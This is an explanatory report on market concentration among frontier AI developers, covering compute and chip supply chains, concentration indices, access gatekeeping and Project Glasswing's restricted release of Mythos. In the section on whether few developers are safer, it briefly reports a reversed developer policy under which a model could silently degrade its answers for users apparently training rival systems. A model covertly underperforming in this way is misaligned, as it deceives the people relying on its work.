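# Concentration of power among frontier AI developers, and interoperability standards for access and attestation

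## What frontier AI developers control and what gatekeeping means

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are only a handful of them, and many other people depend on their decisions about which customers may use a model, which researchers may test it before release, and, where the developer also owns data centres, who may rent the machines. Governments increasingly take part in those decisions. Critics have proposed common technical standards and legal duties to give others access, while engineers have been building ways for one company's computer to prove to another company what software it is running. Whether any of this would help depends on what the developers control and when that control gives them power over others.

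### The developers

One way to define frontier developers is by the computing power they use to train models. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a "large" one also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly, so from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

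The list of frontier developers is shorter when judged by capability, and in December 2026 it consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. When the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead in November with 65 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and puts Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi in the group trying to catch up.

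The order is less settled than those scores suggest. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, with 1527 points in the last full week of November. Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth, and the best-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1488. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. The 22nd model is therefore a decent replacement for the first in ordinary conversation, but the gap shows on hard technical work.

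### From training to product

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Whoever holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves and host the models on machines they own or rent. Outside software reaches a hosted model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. Chat apps and coding tools are built on this API. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the routes to Claude Fable 5.2: Anthropic's own API, the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a chat app and a coding tool. The price is $8 per million input tokens (small units of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

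A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it after the sale, and can change it, retire it, or serve different versions to different people. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is on general sale, while Mythos is available by application to organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. Customers who have built on an API also have to adapt when the developer changes it. When OpenAI changed the access points for its older GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

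An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Publishing them permanently gives up most of the control just described. Users can modify the model and remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. They still need hardware to run it on. The law-review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that open models do not change the concentration in chips and cloud computing.

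How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends a good deal on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, which collects findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months.

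Open models seem to lag further in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model matched the level the closed frontier had reached at least half a year earlier. The lag is also longer on tests with unpublished questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. Artificial Analysis's October rebuild of its index is consistent with this. The rebuild moved most of the index onto private tests or held-out answers, and the gap to the best open model (Kimi, whose weights had not yet been released) grew from 3 points to 12. But the rebuild also added new subjects, so secrecy can't explain all of the change.

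A lag of three to seven months is a fair working figure. The lag behind the leading companies' in-house models is probably longer because, as Raschka notes, these companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### What outsiders need

Compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity to run them, comes first, since nobody can train or run a model without it. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that in 2025 a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 graphics chips for a two-month training run. It couldn't find a suitable contract because cloud providers had moved to multiyear contracts with upfront costs often as high as 30%. Y Combinator eventually opened its own cluster for its start-ups. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav,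 2026) reports that the Indian payments company Juspay expected to wait three to six months for chips even though it could pay for them.

There are also signs of spare capacity. Brokers told The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* in December that some developers may have rented more compute than they can use. Cloud companies with no frontier model of their own often hold the compute, and frontier developers can also be the ones seeking it. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic sought capacity from Meta in 2026 and that Meta, after some debate, decided against it for the time being.

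Other outsiders need to use a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to the partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations. Bank security teams had an obvious use for the model. JPMorgan was a partner, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley said they also had access. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Some excluded banks asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Anthropic soon promised access to British banks. Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* cited an interview in which Anthropic's European head said the banks'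 chief executives wanted "the opportunity to be considered".

Safety evaluators test a model or its developer's claims about it. Customers can wait for the release, but evaluators whose findings are meant to affect it have to ask the developer for the model beforehand. Three outside bodies tested Fable 5.2 before its release: METR, Frontier Design and the British government's AI Security Institute. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but lets the developers decide which evaluators get access.

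### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping is the power to decide who gets something that others need and cannot readily obtain elsewhere, and on what terms. The definition has three conditions:

- Others need the thing. Without it they cannot do something that matters to them, or can do it only much worse.
- Substitutes are poor. The alternatives are weaker, slower to arrive, too costly to switch to, or closed to the same people.
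- The holder sets the terms. It can refuse, pick among applicants or attach conditions, and no law, earlier contract or competitor settles these things for it.

All of these describe a relation between a holder and a particular outsider at a particular time, so a company can be a gatekeeper to one customer and an ordinary supplier to another. Someone who wants help with letters can switch from Anthropic to Google in an afternoon and, judging by the Arena votes, hardly notice the difference. The European bank in April 2026 was in a different position. The British government had just written that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model its institute had assessed before, and Anthropic alone decided who could use it. By November OpenAI had an alternative, GPT-6 Cyber, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that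 OpenAI was also limiting access to approved security customers. Having a second supplier with similar entry rules helps a bank that can meet them, but not one that both suppliers reject.

Gatekeeping is different from having a large market share. Closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to an academic estimate cited by Brookings. These figures show what customers chose, but not whether they had alternatives. Juspay, for example, does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with freely available models on chips it controls, so the makers of those models can't cut it off despite their large share of its coding. Conversely, Mythos Preview is about the clearest case of gatekeeping there is, though its users in April were a few dozen organisations, a negligible share of any market.

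A market is a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it at a lower cost than two could. Such a market can still have competitors. If two cable companies each lay a network under the same street, the second network is wasteful, but as long as both companies survive, neither dominates and every household can switch to the other. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that machine learning has natural-monopoly characteristics. Several of its proposed remedies, such as nondiscrimination rules and regulated rates, leave the costs unchanged but stop the supplier from setting its own terms. A supplier under such rules may remain the only one in the market while losing most of its power as a gatekeeper.

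Regulatory capture, finally, occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense. An agency might relax its limits on farm run-off to please thousands of small farms, none of which has a large share of anything or controls what anyone else can get. Capture can help a gatekeeper, for instance by producing rules that only the incumbents can afford to meet, but a gatekeeper doesn't need it. Anthropic decided which banks could use Mythos without a regulator's help.

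### Refusing everyone, and being overtaken

A developer that trains a much better model and lets nobody outside use it, at any price, is still a gatekeeper under the definition if the need for access is real, because deciding who gets access includes deciding that nobody does. The developer would not break a rule against discrimination, since it treats all outsiders alike. But it can still use the model itself, so access is not equal. California's law requires large developers to provide regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such internal use.

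The weak point in this case is the bank's need for the model. A bank wants a flaw-finding model largely because attackers or competitors may have something similar, and if no one outside the developer has it, the bank can manage without it for longer. A developer that refuses access can still be a gatekeeper even if the refusal is justified. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get access to Mythos and that limiting it was right for now.

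Suppose a rival matches the model six months later. If the rival sells to anyone, the gatekeeping over that level of capability ends, and the delay will have done little harm to much of the economy. For example, a company that wants to automate its customer service can start in July instead of January.

For the bank's security team, six months may be all that matters. The UK's AISI describes the lag of open models in cybersecurity as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A bank without that access gets none of this time. If the rival's model is open-weight, the bank and its attackers receive it on the same day. Epoch AI found that one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published but not yet shipped security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

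The frontier also advances while rivals catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, level with Anthropic's best public model of two months before, came out on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later. If a frontier developer denies access to a user who needs a fixed level of ability, that user can get it elsewhere after a few months. But a user who needs the best model available, because its competitors or attackers will have it, can be shut out indefinitely, even though rivals eventually match each model.

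### Standards, implementations and attestation

A standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together. For example, if several developers accepted the same signed proof that a security team had passed a background check, the team could go through the check once instead of once per developer. An implementation is a working version of a standard. If different groups have written several, a user who is unhappy with one, or finds a serious bug in it, can switch to another.

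Attestation is signed evidence about what hardware and software a remote machine is running. A developer could use it to check that a computer it does not own will keep the developer's model weights sealed before sending them there, and a customer could use it to check the software on a remote machine before sending confidential data. The signature usually traces back to a key that the chip maker controls, so somebody has to decide which makers' keys to accept. A chip maker whose keys are not accepted may end up in the same position as the European banks in April.

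## Why there are few frontier developers and how compute keeps them few

Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low running cost for each answer. A developer with many customers can spread the fixed costs over all of them. The number of developers that remain depends on how the fixed costs compare with what customers spend.

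### How many developers the market can pay for

Suppose customers spend S dollars a year on AI models whatever the price, and n developers sell the same product. The developers all have the same fixed cost of F dollars a year and the same running cost per answer. Each decides how much to supply, and the price settles where customers buy the total supply. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition.

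A developer that supplies more lowers the price of everything it already sells. This hurts a developer with a large share more than one with a small share, so when there are few sellers, they all limit their supply and the price stays well above running cost. If total supply is Q, the price is S/Q, and a developer supplying q gains S/Q × (1 − q/Q) in revenue from one more unit. It stops expanding when that gain equals the running cost of that unit. With n equal developers, q/Q is 1/n, so 1/n of the price is left after running costs. Each developer takes in S/n and has S/n² left to put towards F.

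New developers enter as long as S/n² covers F, so the market ends up with about √(S/F) of them, rounded down. If customers spend $100 billion, the market supports ten developers when the fixed cost is $1 billion and three when it is $10 billion. Each of the three earns $11.1 billion before fixed costs, but a fourth developer would reduce that to $6.25 billion, and all four would lose money. Because of the square root, doubling the number of developers requires a market four times as large.

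The model assumes identical products, identical costs, fixed total spending, and investors who won't fund losses indefinitely. Changing these assumptions can raise or lower the number of developers that survive. If developers of identical products competed by cutting prices instead, the price would fall to running cost, nobody could recover F, and at most one would survive. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this, with prices that barely covered running costs. If products differ, so that programmers prefer one and lawyers another, developers can charge higher prices and more of them survive.

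Prices are now well above running costs, at least at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's share prospectus that 85 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to partners, 66 cents remained. Three equal sellers of an identical product would keep 33 cents. Scarcity probably explains part of the difference, since Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and a seller that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices.

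The formula also gives a small number of developers when real figures are used. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* puts revenue across the whole AI industry at $345 billion a year in October 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in six months, or about $12 billion a year. With these values of S and F, the market supports five developers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, F is $25 billion and the market supports three. Some of the industry's revenue never reaches model developers, and halving S to allow for this gives three developers at Anthropic's costs and two at OpenAI's. These numbers are rough, but a market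 would need to be worth $1.2 trillion a year to support ten developers with Anthropic's fixed costs.

Korinek and Vipra left open whether investment requirements or the market would grow faster. Over the past year AI revenue grew 4.2-fold while OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled. If fixed costs across the industry also tripled, the number of developers the market can support rose by less than a fifth. Developers also partly choose their fixed costs. When a new technique makes last year's capabilities cheaper to reproduce, followers benefit, but the leaders can spend what they save on a better model. This may be why open-weight models can stay only a few months behind while the frontier remains expensive.

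### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and n equal firms score 10,000/n, so four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index at many points in the AI supply chain.

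| Shares of what | Index |
|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 |
| Use of models on the platform OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by developer's country | 5,539 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | about 10,000 |

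About twenty equal developers would produce a score of 490, yet only four companies are at the top of the capability rankings. The score is low because it is based on the number of models released, so a model that a billion people use counts the same as one that hardly anyone uses. Suppose nine developers each release two models in a year, and one of them takes 80% of all spending while the other eight take 2.5% each. The index would be 1,111 if calculated from releases and 6,450 if calculated from spending. The sample also uses a broad definition of the frontier, with 164 models in 2025 alone.

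Grouping the same releases by country gives a very different result, because Chinese organisations made 79 of the 164 and American ones made 68. The index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the latest value is provisional and based on only 23 models.

Usage is a better basis than releases, but OpenRouter is an unusual place to measure it. The platform passes requests to many models, so its customers find switching easy. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity there in July. That can't be representative of spending if closed models take nearly all the revenue, as the estimate Brookings cites suggests. Akimitsu describes the figure as a proxy from a single platform. The true index for paid use of frontier models is probably well above 1,150.

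Concentration can also be measured by compute. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI used 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If these five are the whole market, the concentration index is about 2,220, but most of that comes from counting only five firms, since five equal firms would score 2,000. Epoch AI puts all the AI compute then running in the world at 16 million H100-equivalents, and measured as shares of that total, the same five contribute only about 325 points. The five-firm measure suits the question of who can train the next frontier model, while the 325-point figure is more relevant to a start-up that needs a few hundred chips from any supplier.

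### Chips and data centres

Akimitsu argues that the competition debate focuses on the wrong end of the supply chain. The concentration index for model developers is probably too low, but the argument holds because chip making is so clearly concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American merger review cannot create a second supplier. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu also points out that a cheap input can be as dangerous as an expensive one. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which makes up so little of a chip's cost that a price rise would hardly matter, but a cutoff could stop production.

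Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, gives Nvidia's Blackwell generation about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026. Blackwell's share was 73% for running agents, which work through long tasks and need a lot of fast memory. Google's newest chip in the comparison had about 14%.

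Most of these chips go to a few buyers. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, mostly in its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The five companies' capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% from a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

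Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google's and Meta's AI divisions can use their parent companies' machines, which they share with advertising, search and, in Google's case, outside customers.

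The general cloud market is less concentrated than the chip market. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, and specialists such as CoreWeave were taking share, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза*. A company has plenty of choice if it wants to host a website, but if it wants a million of the latest chips it has to arrange this with one of a few owners, usually years in advance.

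### Long contracts and shareholdings

Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in compute commitments when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Many of the contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the machines, including at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, about 80% of the commitments were non-cancelable or owed regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

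Contracts like these give a cloud company enough certainty to build a data centre and give the developer compute it could not buy at short notice. They also make entry harder. A newcomer must commit billions before it knows whether its model will sell, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt the company. The alternative is short-term compute, which Anthropic says usually costs more per unit, if it is available at all. The start-up that could not find 120 chips for two months was a low-priority buyer in the same market. Once a developer has signed, it must pay for the machines whether or not it uses them, so it has a strong incentive to keep them busy and to cut prices if a new rival appears.

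SpaceXAI, which trains its own frontier-scale models, is due to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After the initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if it finds something better, but a competitor can also withdraw a large amount of Anthropic's compute.

Anthropic's suppliers have also become its shareholders. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion, and Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11%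 in 2023. All three big cloud companies build or sell models that compete with Claude.

Some of these ties have become less exclusive. In 2024, as Korinek and Vipra describe, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, to agree not to back its rivals. By 2026, OpenAI was renting compute from several companies, and Microsoft and Nvidia both owned shares in Anthropic. Each developer can now bargain with more suppliers, but the same few suppliers profit from several developers at once and may prefer that those developers not compete too hard.

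### Moving between chip makers

A developer that rents Nvidia chips from several clouds still depends on Nvidia and on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Engineers can write most of a model in general frameworks that work with several makers' hardware. But the steps that take up most of the computing time often use routines hand-tuned for one chip's memory and number formats, and the software that links thousands of chips also differs between makers. To switch to another maker's chips, a developer has to rewrite, retune and retest these parts, and its models will run more slowly for a while. The US Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about CUDA in 2024, while investigating Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that helps customers use their chips more efficiently.

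CUDA is not an absolute barrier for the largest developers. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In Tom's Hardware's list of Anthropic's contracts, Google's TPUs account for just over half of the total value and Nvidia's chips for just under a third. Anthropic would not commit some $400 billion to hardware that its software can't use. But it does not disclose which chips train which models, so the contracts don't show how easily it could move a particular job from one type of chip to another.

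The cost of switching to another type of chip is mostly engineering, and it doesn't grow much with the number of chips. Suppose supporting a second type takes $50 million a year in salaries and testing. That would be 0.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute for research and internal use, but it could be more than a start-up's whole budget. Lock-in through chip software therefore adds another fixed cost that large developers can afford and that makes it harder for small ones to grow.

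Switching can also replace one dependence with another. Using TPUs frees Anthropic from Nvidia's software but ties it to a chip design owned by Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. And a shortage at TSMC, which does 90% of advanced chip packaging, could delay both Nvidia's and Google's chips.

### Dividing the work or shutting rivals out

Korinek and Vipra set out the case for and against close ties between suppliers and developers. One benefit is that close ties can remove a double markup. Suppose one cloud company is the only source of compute and one developer is the only seller of models. Nobody will pay more than $100 for the product, each dollar off the price brings in one more customer, and running costs are zero. If the companies act separately, the cloud company charges the developer $50 per customer, the developer charges each customer $75, and 25 customers buy.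 If they act as one, the best price is $50 and 50 customers buy. Joint profit rises from $1,875 to $2,500, so both the companies and the customers gain. Close ties also make it safer to invest in specialised equipment. Once a developer has rewritten its software for one chip, the chip's owner can impose worse terms unless a long contract fixes them.

A minority shareholding achieves only part of this. If a cloud company owns 10% of a developer, it gets ten cents of each extra dollar the developer earns but keeps all of its own markup, so it has little reason to lower that markup. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the cloud marketplaces kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales in 2025. Anthropic says that, in return, the clouds' sales networks could bring Claude to customers faster than Anthropic could have on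 its own.

The objection is that the same ties can foreclose rivals, which means using control of an input or a sales channel to keep competitors out. A cloud company could give its own model the newest chips, charge competing developers more, or rank its own model first in its marketplace. It can also see a competing developer's prices and contract terms. Anthropic warns its investors about nearly all of this. Such warnings are weak evidence, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

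The cloud companies do not appear to have tried to shut Anthropic out so far. Google has sold Anthropic, its closest competitor, well over $100 billion of its best chips and paid for part of Anthropic's growth. If Google had refused, it would have lost that revenue, and Anthropic could have gone to Amazon. Meta's decision not to rent capacity to Anthropic is weak evidence about its motive, since Meta has no cloud business.

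Foreclosure is a more plausible worry for developers that don't yet exist. The partnerships probably increased competition at first, since there might well have been one fewer frontier developer without Amazon's and Google's money and machines. But newcomers can't use the capacity that current developers have reserved into the 2030s, and the clouds have little reason to fund a company that would take customers from firms they partly own. Large AI companies are also spreading along the chain. *The small club of AI giants* (Hindustan Times, 2026) summarises a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, which found that those listed in the United States are now active in three or more layers on average.

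### Competition between models

Models have nevertheless become better and cheaper. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, roughly halving each year. The OECD also found that the number of developers with a model offering the best quality available at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically keeps that position for only a few months.

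This is good evidence of competition for ordinary uses. It is weaker evidence about the top of the market, because a cheap model of middling quality qualifies for the list if no better model costs the same, so the eight developers listed do not all offer substitutes for the most capable model. The price index measures the cost of a given amount of text, but agents use far more text per task, so a company's total bill may well rise even if the index falls.

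There are also signs of rivalry among the leading developers. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Understanding AI suggests that some customers may have switched to OpenAI. The lead has also changed hands often, which counts against one of Korinek and Vipra's main worries, that the developer with the best model will use it to build the next one faster and so pull further ahead each time. If this feedback loop were already strong, the same company should keep the lead. The loop could still become strong later, particularly if developers keep their best models for internal use.

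*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) considers four possible futures, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Frontier developers earn the profits their share prices imply only if models remain distinctive and expensive to build. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four futures. Even with strong competition between models, a few companies could therefore control the chips and compute that every developer needs.

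### Whether few developers are safer

Some researchers see an advantage in having few developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training needs such large and visible infrastructure that regulators can focus on five to ten companies. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A government could make access to advanced chips conditional on safety assessments. Having fewer competitors might also reduce the temptation to skip safety work to get ahead. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may have to take priority over competition if AI becomes dangerous enough.

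Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the opposite view. His main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade the model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after criticism from researchers, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He also argues that researchers find errors by checking each other's work, which they can't do if the only way to reach the frontier is to join one of a few secretive companies. He wants a publicly supported research commons with substantial compute, and concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest developers. Korinek and Vipra have a broader concern that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, whoever controls it would have political and social power as well as market power.

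The effects of this concentration depend heavily on whether anyone oversees the few developers. Five companies are easier to inspect than fifty, but each is harder to discipline when the economy relies on it. The capital spending of the five largest investors came to 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026. Governments can also use their leverage for purposes other than safety, and they gain more by pressing one developer when there are fewer of them. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Courts have since ruled both ways, and both sides are appealing.

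Belfield's argument also depends more on concentrated hardware than on concentrated developers. Regulators can see a large training run because it needs a huge data centre full of scarce chips, and they could still see it if thirty developers rented data centres from the same five owners. Thirty developers would need more evaluators, and more of them might cut corners, but a government that can monitor the chips has less need to limit the number of developers. The case for having few developers is strongest for the newest and most dangerous capabilities, and it weakens within months as open-weight models catch up. Belfield, too, would find the case much less convincing if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge data centres unnecessary.

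## Who may use the most capable models

In 2025 and 2026 people and companies went without leading models for four main reasons, which differ in who made the decision and in what the excluded user could do about it:

- The developer withholds a model from general sale and picks a few users itself. Everyone else has to wait or ask.
- The developer vets users and relaxes its safeguards for those who pass. Someone who fails can try to meet the requirements.
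- The developer cuts off a competitor. The customer would have to change its product or its owner to get back in.
- A government bars certain users. They can't get in by proving that they are trustworthy, and the developer can't make an exception for them.

### Withholding a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave members of Project Glasswing access to it instead of putting it on sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The launch partners were to use the model for defensive security work, mostly finding and fixing flaws before attackers find them. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125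 per million output tokens, about three times what Fable 5.2 costs now, but Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) explains how the company chose a second group of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic selected organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Under this criterion, a small bank or software company had little chance of joining, however good its security team was. Members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion, although Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools.

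The American government also had some influence over the list. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that the government opposed wider access on security grounds. The June expansion followed several weeks of work with the government and the existing partners.

### Whether Glasswing breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. For most others, they weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Section 1 doesn't cover a company that acts alone.

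Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing is clearly a joint action and risks breaching Section 1 in two ways. First, the partners privately exchange technical data and best practices, and the Department of Justice holds that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices. The second risk is a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, in which companies jointly deny something to outsiders. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers can't, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms lack. When Mythos goes on general sale, outsiders' products may be easier to attack than the partners' products.

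Singh also doubts that the danger justifies the secrecy. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as potentially too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it had warned of did not follow when it released the model.

One weakness of the boycott argument is that a supplier choosing its own customers normally acts alone. For a boycott, the partners would have had to agree, with Anthropic or with each other, to keep others out. Anthropic's announcements present the selection as its own, and the group roughly quadrupled in two months, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude rivals. Singh's case would be much stronger if a partner turned out to have used its contact with Anthropic to keep a competitor off the list.

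The information-sharing argument depends on what the partners tell each other. Details of an unfixed flaw don't help companies coordinate prices, and security teams have good reason to limit who sees them. The argument would be stronger if the partners discussed product plans or customers.

Singh proposes a modest remedy that doesn't depend on winning either argument. Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a proposed collaboration. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. For Glasswing, a review could limit how long the exclusivity lasts, what the partners may use the model for and what they may share. Someone other than Anthropic would also have asked who was missing from the list of partners and why.

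### The security case for restricting Mythos

A head start with the most capable models helps defenders because fixing software flaws takes time. Somebody has to find each flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and get users to install it. According to Anthropic, finding flaws is no longer the slow part, because Mythos-class models find more than people can check and repair. If everybody had received these models on the same day, defenders would have had to repair every serious flaw in a target before attackers could exploit any one of them.

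People outside the group also benefit. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs widely used code, every user can install the repair, including companies that Anthropic turned away. This addresses much of Singh's worry about outsiders, but it doesn't protect software that an excluded company wrote itself. That gap worried European banks, many of which still rely on ageing systems.

The case also depends on how dangerous Mythos Preview was. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, written on launch day, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning. The AI Security Institute found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

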